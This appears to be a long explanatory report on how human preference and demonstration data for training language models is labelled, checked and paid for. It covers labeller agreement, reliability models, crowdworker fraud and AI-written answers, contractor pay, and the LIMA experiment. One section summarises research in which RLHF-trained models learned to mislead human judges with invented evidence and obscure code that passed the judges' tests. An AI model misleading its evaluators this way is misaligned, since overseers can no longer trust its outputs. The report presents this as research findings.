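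The reward models may have been better judges than their low scores suggest, because "accurate" here means matching one labeller's choice. Suppose labellers pick the better answer in a near tie only 60% of the time. A reward model that picked it 90% of the time would match them on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, of pairs. Meta responded by adding a margin to the training loss, which required a wider gap between the two answers' scores when labellers stated a stronger preference. This improved accuracy mainly on the clearer pairs.

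Disagreement might come from the items, the people or the way a project asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate these causes by having 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data. Two students judged each pair in two formats, at different times. In one format, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer, or neither, and recorded how much better it was.

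Agreement was moderate in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did so in the other. When the researchers converted each student's ratings into choices, these matched the same student's direct choices only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' direct choices matched each other (59%).

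The result suggests that few pairs are ambiguous under every format, so rewording a task may resolve some disagreements that look inherent. But Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, and students given detailed guidelines might have been more consistent. When the researchers removed the 10% to 13% of items with the largest disagreements, kappa rose to at least 0.70, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. That description goes too far, because removing disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right.

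How ties are counted can also change the agreement rate. The students' direct choices matched 59% of the time if "no preference" counted as a separate answer, and 81% if it counted as a match for any answer. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 pairs, but its calculation excludes some samples. Agreement rates from different projects are therefore hard to compare.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that even experts' disagreements can be informative, and that researchers shouldn't treat them only as errors. Majority voting discards that information. If 60% of pharmacists would give the short answer and 40% the long one, a majority label records only that the short answer is better.

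### Gold items and reliability models

Gold items are comparisons that a specialist has labeled in advance, so they have an answer key that ordinary comparisons lack. Managers check each person's labels against this key and can then retrain or remove people who score badly.

A short test gives only a rough estimate of someone's accuracy. If a vendor uses 20 gold items with a pass mark of 16, a labeller who is right 84% of the time will fail about one time in five, and one who is right only 70% of the time will pass about one time in four. Longer tests separate the two much better, but for every gold item the vendor has to pay both the specialist and the labellers, who produce no new data while answering it.

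Vendors can also estimate reliability without gold items, provided that several people label each item. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979:

1. For each item, take the majority label as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each labeller with these guesses, and estimate how often the labeller gives each possible label when the guess is right.
3. Recalculate the most probable label for every item, giving more weight to reliable labellers.
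4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 95% of the time, and that Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana prefers the vague warning about ibuprofen, while Ben and Carl prefer the flat yes. Ana's choice multiplies the odds in favour of the warning by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Ben's and Carl's choices each divide them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the odds start out even, they end at 19/2.25, or about 8.4 to 1, so the method picks the warning with 89% confidence, whereas a majority vote would have picked the flat yes.

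MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a later method for detecting labellers who aren't trying. It assumes that, for each item, a labeller either gives the true label or ignores the item and follows a habit, such as always clicking the first option. A labeller's competence is the estimated probability that they are not following a habit. MACE adjusts its estimates of the competences, habits and true labels together until they best explain the labels collected.

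*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used MACE to filter the work of about 2,500 crowdworkers, who judged from a tweet how long its author would stay in a city. Each tweet had five labels. The researchers first discarded about 30% of the labels for failed checks or random clicking. For each batch, they then calculated each worker's competence, removed all the labels from the lowest-scoring worker and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, repeating these steps until alpha reached 0.6. They combined the remaining labels, an average of 2.5 per tweet, in a vote weighted by competence.

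Alpha averaged 0.68 at the end, but the procedure couldn't have stopped below 0.6, so this is weak evidence of accuracy. A second set of labels, from four language models, matched the human labels on only 36% of tweets. In the most common disagreement, the human label was a stay of less than a day and the models' label was more than a month. The shortest category held 39% of tweets in the filtered human labels, but only about 15% of the final dataset after the researchers resolved the conflicts. They must have overturned or dropped many labels that had passed the filter.

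Methods like these depend on the majority usually being right. Suppose four labellers who know little about medicine all believe that ibuprofen is harmless, and the fifth is a pharmacist. On questions about painkillers, the method will start by treating the majority's mistaken label as correct, so the pharmacist will look unreliable. Each repetition will then give the pharmacist's labels less weight, and a filter that removes the lowest scorer would remove the pharmacist. Gold items labelled by other pharmacists could prevent this, but the project would have to find those pharmacists.

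### Experts and crowds

Recent comparisons of experts with crowdworkers show that averaging crowdworkers' labels works on some tasks and fails on others. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that it worked well for hate speech on TikTok. Crowdworkers often disagreed, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.47, but when an independent expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers, the expert matched the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another, as one would expect if the workers' mistakes were mostly noise.

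Judging emotional support gave a very different result. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared crowdworkers with three experts on 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another replied. The labellers answered 21 kinds of question, such as whether the reply dismissed the person's emotions. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, but only 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but its table of results supports 0.33.)

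The crowdworkers mostly erred by rating too high, with averages above the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. One reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of the four crowdworkers who rated it agreed, while the others credited it with validating emotions, showing understanding or encouraging the person to say more. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap with the experts, and neither did giving workers hired through Upwork an hour of training.

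On six of nine questions about how the reply would make someone feel, however, the crowd's ratings were closer to those of the people who had received the support, with a median kappa of 0.33 against the experts' 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups inflated their ratings out of politeness. Even so, a developer has to decide whether it wants replies that people say they like or replies that communication specialists consider good, because its choice of labellers partly determines which it gets.

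Experts can also disagree when a concept is vague. In Kumar's study, the median kappa between experts was 0.76 for whether a reply explored the person's experiences, but 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which had pairs of expert ratings for 60 items, reports agreement ranging from 0.80 for soothing to 0.40 for endorsement. For vague concepts, clearer questions might help more than additional experts.

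Crowdworkers fall short on easier items as well as hard ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers disagreed more about ambiguous texts, as expected. But they agreed with the study's human coders less than the coders agreed with one another, even on tasks where the coders were highly consistent.

### Confident and persuasive answers

Style can mislead attentive labellers too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check model outputs for ten kinds of error and a separate group rate the same outputs for overall quality. The quality ratings fell sharply when an answer refused a reasonable request, but much less when it contained a factual error. Training on these ratings would teach a model that refusing a reasonable request is a worse fault than making a factual error.

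The workers were paying attention. To check this, the researchers sometimes included an answer written for a different prompt, and workers rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor first impression apparently affected their other judgements.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to produce reference labels. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The reference labels weren't fully independent, since the researchers knew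 what they were testing. Still, the pattern would explain why labellers might prefer a flat yes about ibuprofen to a hesitant warning.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it rewards errors that labellers miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged a model's answers from before and after this training. On a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens and the model's argument for its choice. On a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Judges earned more when they were right.

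The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments or one built from general preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests of their own. They did not design any of the rewards to encourage deception.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
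|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The reading models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong choice. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less, so the imperfect reward had caused the problem.

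Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. With the first reading reward, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If every judge had that error rate on every question, a majority of three would be right only 37% of the time. The models were small and the time limits were tight, but labellers on commercial projects also work to target times.

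Comparing labellers' agreement with one another to their agreement with a trusted reference can reveal shared mistakes. If mistakes are independent, labellers should match the reference more often than they match one another, because only one person's mistakes can cause a mismatch with the reference. For two equally likely labels, kappa with a perfect reference is then the square root of kappa between labellers. The same rule holds for correlations and is close enough for a rough check in other cases.

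| Task (measure) | Between labellers | Expected with reference, if mistakes are independent | Actual, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on TikTok (kappa) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Correctness of programs (correlation) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The hate speech figures are consistent with labelers making mostly independent mistakes. In Wen's programming task, the judges agreed with one another more often than with the full set of tests, which is strong evidence that they were missing the same faults. A project can check for shared mistakes with only a modest sample of trustworthy labels, but not with an agreement rate alone.

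Redesigning the task can sometimes reduce a bias that extra labels would only repeat. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies lessons from survey research to data collection, noting that survey respondents take shortcuts, skip instructions and react to the order of questions. In an experiment it describes, labellers marked more tweets as hate speech and more as offensive language when the two questions were on separate screens, and models trained on those labels performed better. People also tend to accept a suggested label without correcting it, and the same risk probably applies to labellers who edit a model's answer. The paper recommends testing instructions on a small group, showing items in random order and recording how long each judgement takes.

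Outsiders often can't tell whether a project took such precautions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers usually described how they recruited labellers (90.4% of tasks) and the labellers' expertise (86.5%). Far fewer released the guidelines (34.1%) or reported any training (18.7%). Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that created datasets. The researchers picked papers that mentioned human labelling prominently, so the true rates may be lower.

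In their own work, people who extracted the same details from a smaller set of papers agreed 79.2% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.585. Many details were so rarely present that two readers could agree just by marking them as missing.

### Quality of written answers

Agreement scores are a poor measure of demonstration quality, because good answers can differ and two people who copied the same mistaken web page would give identical answers.

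Reviewers can grade each answer against a rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it mentions the kidneys. A project can then calculate kappa, a measure of agreement, for each criterion, although reviewers who agree may still overlook the same errors. Researchers can also compare demonstrations with a current model's answers, as Meta did for Llama 2.

The most direct substitute is to measure what the data does to a model. In an ablation, a developer trains two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets the new data, and compares them on tasks that neither has seen. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese data companies, describes model developers running ablations on the data they buy and blacklisting vendors whose data turns out to be very poor. One team divided its model's abilities into more than 20 basic skills and 80 to 90 areas of use. Researchers then added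 data for individual skills or areas and checked which abilities had improved.

An ablation measures the effect of a whole batch, so it can't identify the bad answers inside it. Small effects are also hard to detect, because when judges compare two equally good models on 1,000 prompts, chance alone can move the win rate three percentage points from 50%. If the judges favour confident answers, a batch that teaches confident mistakes may also pass the test.

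### Audits of tasks that experts had approved

People still have to make sure that automatic checks are fair, even though these checks seem to avoid the problem of biased judges. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check the results. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

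OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task didn't require. One test accepted only solutions containing a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
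- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, often because the original programmer had fixed several problems at once.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks it covered, or 59.4%. That rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks weren't a random sample and faulty tasks are more common among those a strong model appears to fail. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the full 500, and any faults in the other 362 would add to that. Using faulty tests as a reward in training would penalise correct solutions.

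Three independent reviews had missed these faults, most likely because a reviewer who reads the original solution beside its tests sees that they fit and may not imagine a different correct solution. A fourth reviewer working the same way would probably have missed many of the same faults. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew that a capable model kept failing these tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

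Checking this thoroughly takes a lot of skilled work. Selecting the tasks for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews, or ten for every task OpenAI kept, and the audit added at least 828 more. The engineers who can find such faults are also the ones vendors would hire to write new tasks, so at this level of difficulty, checking data and producing it require the same scarce experts.

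## Reports of spam, AI-written answers and unstable work

OpenAI's audits depended on engineers who knew the subject and examined every task closely. A developer that buys data from a vendor can't assume the same of the people on its project, some of whom may paste in a chatbot's answers or claim degrees they don't have.

Most of the evidence of spam, AI-written answers and unstable work comes from journalists, leaked files and lawsuits. An interview or a leaked memo can show that something happened on one project, but seldom how common it is. People with grievances are also more likely to contact a reporter, and a court complaint gives only one side's allegations. For AI-written answers, researchers have also run experiments that measure how often participants submit them.

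### Two experiments on AI-written answers

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They chose the task partly because it is hard work for a person and easy for a chatbot, so their result is probably close to a worst case for chatbot use by workers. They obtained 46 usable summaries from 44 people.

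Existing detectors weren't accurate enough. GPTZero, a popular one, recognised only six of ten summaries that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers trained their own detector. They used human-written summaries from a study published in 2019 and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same abstracts. The detector correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back from training. It gave each new summary a probability of having been written by a model, and the estimated share of model-written summaries depended on how high a probability the researchers required.

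| Probability required | Summaries counted as AI-written | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 of 46 | 46% | 31–61% |
| 98% | 15 of 46 | 33% | 20–45% |

The two ends of the headline estimate, 33% and 46%, therefore come from two different cutoffs. With so few summaries, the true rate on this task could plausibly have been from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded workers' keystrokes, which gave them a partial check on the estimate. Five workers typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five summaries as human-written. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it classed ten as AI-written. Both results fit the estimate, though the samples are tiny.

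A larger follow-up found somewhat lower rates. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers, and estimated that 33% to 35% used a model. They then gave another 720 workers one of nine versions of the task, each with a different combination of requests and obstacles. The estimate was 27.6% with neither a request nor an obstacle. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told workers directly not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy the text. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made almost no difference.

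Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT wasn't a reliable check either. The researchers identified 31 people who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted using it.

The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones did (40% compared with 31%), but they were much more similar to one another. A reviewer who read the summaries one at a time might therefore prefer the AI-written ones and notice the sameness only after reading a whole batch. Telling workers not to use a model also led them to keep fewer key terms, even in the summaries that the detector classed as human.

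Both experiments used a single writing task on general crowdwork platforms in summer 2023. Specialists who could lose a well-paid contract may behave differently, and today's chatbots can do far more of the work that vendors sell.

### Pay, speed and the temptation to use a chatbot

The researchers estimated that a summary took about four minutes, which made the pay $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the abstract into ChatGPT and finished in one minute would have earned $60 an hour. When pay is per task, workers who save time this way earn more per hour than those who do the job honestly.

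Hourly pay weakens this incentive, but target times restore some of it. The retail expert described earlier turned to chatbots as her targets tightened. She earned nothing extra by using them, but she was trying to keep her job.

A labeller who uses a chatbot to save time is relying on the same kind of system they are paid to improve. Suppose the labeller asks a chatbot which of the two ibuprofen answers is better and submits its choice. The developer has then paid a person's wage for AI feedback that it could have generated itself for a fraction of a cent, and has recorded it as human judgement. If the chatbot and the model in training make the same mistake, the supposed human check will confirm it. Submitting a chatbot's text as a demonstration adds another risk, because training on model output can degrade a model.

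### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. Their work includes making the chatbot less sycophantic. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that some gets through.

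A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors on OpenAI's projects used AI to do such work. The article draws on internal documents, one of which put the workforce on some projects at more than 10,000, and on interviews with three contractors. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that it was the fastest way to lose the job. Another source admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

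Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. A Mercor spokeswoman had already said, in a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. A vendor has little reason to invent that, so it is better evidence than an anonymous interview. Neither article gives a rate. One contractor had seen "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands, which might be 1% of them or 20%, and nobody knows how many others were never caught.

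Some contractors review other contractors' work, and their instructions forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers also can't use AI, even to correct the grammar of their comments. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion, and they judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue.

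The ban on detectors makes sense on a project this large. Suppose 10,000 contractors each submit one answer, and 1,000 of them used a chatbot. A detector that flags 60% of AI-written answers, as GPTZero did in the small test above, and 5% of human-written ones would catch 600 of the chatbot users and miss 400. It would also flag 450 people who had done their own work, and they would make up 43% of everyone flagged.

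Reviewers make mistakes too, and they have instructions not to tell suspected labellers what raised suspicion, because that would make the next attempt easier to hide. An innocent labeller who writes quickly and often uses dashes may therefore have trouble contesting a dismissal. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes project files that the vendor Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. In these files, managers had marked some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

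Cox also spoke to a contractor who worked on projects for various AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor felt guilty about doing the work at all, but doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

That doubt is reasonable if the work is spread evenly. In a pool of 300 people who are each right 84% of the time (the rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers), one person clicking at random lowers overall accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. But a few people often do most of the work. One person clicking at random among the roughly 20 workers who produced 80% of Anthropic's data would have lowered its accuracy by more than a percentage point.

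A saboteur also does more damage than a random clicker to each item they label. A majority vote of three honest labellers is right 93% of the time. If one of the three clicks at random, the majority is right 84% of the time, so the project pays for three labels but gets the accuracy of one honest labeller. If one deliberately picks the answer they think is worse, the majority is right only 75% of the time.

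### Spam and false credentials at Scale AI

The most detailed account of fraud comes from Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale AI's programme, called "Bulba Experts", was supposed to employ experts in their fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

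Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were paid because catching them all was nearly impossible. Some who were caught came back by disguising their internet location. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work recalled receiving 800 spammers in one allocation. Another former contributor said, "They just hired everybody who could breathe." According to the manager, clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them.

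To regain control, Scale AI told supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, the kind of AI-text detector that OpenAI's contractors are now told to avoid. Memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This rule excludes honest specialists in those countries, and spammers can get around it with software that disguises their location.

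A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before delivery. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the documents are good evidence that a lot of spam entered the programme, while the company's reply is about how much of it reached Google. Only Google's records of the batches it received could show that, and Google hasn't published them. Even if Scale AI caught every bad entry, it would have paid for many of them and spent reviewers' time on the rest.

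False credentials do more harm than gibberish on difficult material, because the errors are harder to recognise. Someone pretending to be a pharmacist can write a fluent, confident and wrong answer about ibuprofen, which a reviewer without medical training would probably approve. Verifying a degree costs far less than having a second pharmacist check every answer. Mercor, a competitor, later used background checks, which suggests it thought verification was worth paying for.

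Scale AI may have had enough qualified people. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, by the labour sociologist Casilli, describes an investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored that found thousands of highly qualified workers, recruited around the world as "AI tutors", had been left idle. If both reports are right, the industry was paying unqualified people for expert work while qualified people waited for tasks. In that case, the industry lacked the ability to tell them apart and match them with the right projects.

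### Closed projects and falling pay

Vendors were ending contracts at short notice well before the current demand for experts. Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023) reported that in March of that year Invisible Technologies had dropped dozens of people who were training OpenAI's models.

The best-documented recent case is Mercor's Instagram project for Meta, described earlier, where pay fell from $21 to $16 an hour. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* calls the original project Musen and its replacement Nova. Managers had told workers that Musen would run until the end of the year, then closed it in November, citing "project scope changes". The email about Nova gave promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours as reasons for the lower rate. Someone who worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need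 just over 39 on Nova to earn the same $630.

A contractor who joined Nova said that colleagues had wanted to boycott it but couldn't afford to. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* quotes workers interviewed by Forbes as saying that Musen had already been pausing and cutting promised hours. Mercor called the claims "inaccurate" but didn't tell Business Insider which ones, and said it makes clear from the start that the work is temporary. Emails and several independent interviews support the main facts, and Mercor's unspecific denial does little to weaken that evidence.

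Google also ended the contracts of more than 200 people who worked on its AI products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. Some were told that the project was in a "ramp-down", while others suspected that the reason was complaints about pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the US labour relations board, and Slashdot quotes documents suggesting that their employer, GlobalLogic, was using raters to train a system that could replace them. In 2025, xAI dropped more than 500 general labellers to focus on better-paid specialists. The Daily Dot reported that when Scale AI cut contractors, a spokesperson told Inc. that this "was not a layoff" because it affected only people on project-based work, and that they had received severance.

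Specialists can earn far more. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week. An advertised maximum doesn't show how many people received it, or for how many hours. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the company's average pay at $95 an hour and its rivals' at about $30. Mercor pays the average contractor roughly $350 a week, which would cover less than four hours' work at $95 an hour.

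Four hours a week at $95 an hour may suit someone with another income very well. The lawyer Sara Kubik, who does the work to supplement her earnings, told the Wall Street Journal that it had taught her the limitations of AI. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who had lost his job, did not mind critiquing AI-written articles for Mercor, because he thought AI would advance whether or not he took part. Even Katya, the copywriter in Dzieza's investigation, enjoyed her first project and thought the pay was good. When the project closed, she had been saving the first and last months' rent she needed to move into a flat, according to a Chinese version of the investigation on the news site ifeng.

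TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* found that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for a detector that would filter toxic text. The investigation is strong evidence that some people earned very little for distressing work, but it has little bearing on the quality of demonstrations or comparisons, because these workers weren't producing either.

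### Lawsuits over employment status

Most labellers in the United States work as independent contractors, so they have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks that employees get, and the vendor avoids payroll taxes. Several lawsuits argue that vendors control the work so closely that the labellers are really employees.

Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, filed one of the first lawsuits. He alleged that the company attracted people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The law firm blog King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale AI agreed to settle the case for $12.5 million, a small amount compared with the $14.3 billion that Meta invested in the company. The settlement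 doesn't prove the allegations, because it ends the case without a ruling.

The lawyers behind an early suit against Scale AI later sued its rival Surge AI. *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* (Dzieza) reports that the complaint accuses Surge of dictating how and when people work and of not paying for the extensive training and tests they must complete first. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) describes a suit filed in Texas in May that accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor opened an investigation into Scale AI and then dropped it.

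These cases matter for data quality as well as for pay. Training labellers, testing them, setting their hours and correcting their work help make labels consistent, but they are also signs of an employer's control. A vendor that wants to keep its workers legally independent may therefore have a reason to supervise them less than good data requires.

### Whether instability makes the data worse

Workers and their advocates often argue, plausibly, that insecure work produces bad data. Labellers get faster with practice, so a vendor that closes a project and reopens it with new people loses skill it has already paid for. Insecurity can also push people to work while tired, when they are likely to miss things in comparing two long answers. After her first project vanished, Katya accepted another job on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice and worked until she had to sleep.

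Tight deadlines may do more harm than job insecurity itself. In press reports that Slashdot quotes, raters on Google's AI products said that shorter time limits made the product worse. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation that called such raters "overworked, underpaid". The raters are well placed to know which checks they skip, but they also have an interest in longer deadlines and can't see how the model would have turned out with more careful ratings.

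Some evidence weighs against blaming spam on low pay and unstable work. Low pay didn't drive people to spam Scale AI's expert programme. A former contributor told Inc. that "people made so much money", and they seem to have spammed it because nobody checked. A vendor that can remove people quickly can also do so with spammers, and fear of removal might make some labellers more careful. Experts with other income, such as a radiologist with a hospital salary, probably don't need the project to last.

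None of these reports measures the effect of unstable work. They don't compare labellers in secure and insecure jobs, and the workers they quote also faced low pay, short deadlines and poor supervision. The experiments on Mechanical Turk and Prolific come closer to measuring quality, but the researchers varied the instructions and the obstacles to copying, and everyone had the same one-off job.

Vendors could fairly easily measure whether job insecurity makes labellers less accurate. They could guarantee a random half of the labellers on a project a fixed number of hours for three months, leave the rest on the usual terms, and give both groups the same pay rate, deadlines and gold items. If secure labellers were right 80% of the time and insecure ones 75%, about 1,100 independent judgements from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The real number would be higher because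 one person's judgements aren't fully independent, but Musen alone had 5,000 people.

Mercor and Meta may already have data on whether a pay cut affects accuracy. Many of the same people did nearly identical tasks on Musen and Nova at different rates of pay. If the projects used comparable gold items, the companies could compare each person's accuracy before and after the cut. They would have to account for practice, longer hours and the loss of people who refused the lower rate, who may well have had the best alternatives.

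## Experiments on how much human data is needed

If a model needed only a thousand examples, a few specialists could check every one, and careless or dishonest labellers would matter much less. Several well-known experiments suggest that a thousand examples can be enough for some purposes.

### One thousand chosen examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Most of the answers came from websites where people had written them for other users.

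| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers | 200 |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 |

The researchers took top-rated Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least ten and discarded any that were very short, very long or in the first person. By rating the answers, the site's users had already done for free much of the reviewing that a company would have to pay for.

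Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading models of April 2023.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

These figures include ties, so crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The result against DaVinci003 is more striking because OpenAI had trained that model with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 examples. The test may have favoured LIMA slightly, because the researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts and acknowledge that their writers had been in contact with the writers of the training examples.

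To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time. They used a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6.

- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers produced a model that scored about half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity:** 2,000 Stack Exchange answers on varied questions worked better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. The two sites differ in other ways too, so this test is less clean.
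- **Quantity:** up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange answers brought no improvement.

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. On this view, a base model may already have learned that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, and only has to learn to answer like a pharmacist rather than a stranger on a forum.

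"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" gives its best evidence in a small test of conversation. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples could hardly teach a model to hold a conversation, so it probably learned most of what it needed in pre-training.

The quantity test is weaker evidence because all the extra examples came from one website, and a grader judging helpfulness could easily miss an improvement in a skill such as mathematics. LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet, the model recommended an antihistamine and described the available tablets.

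### Removing bad examples

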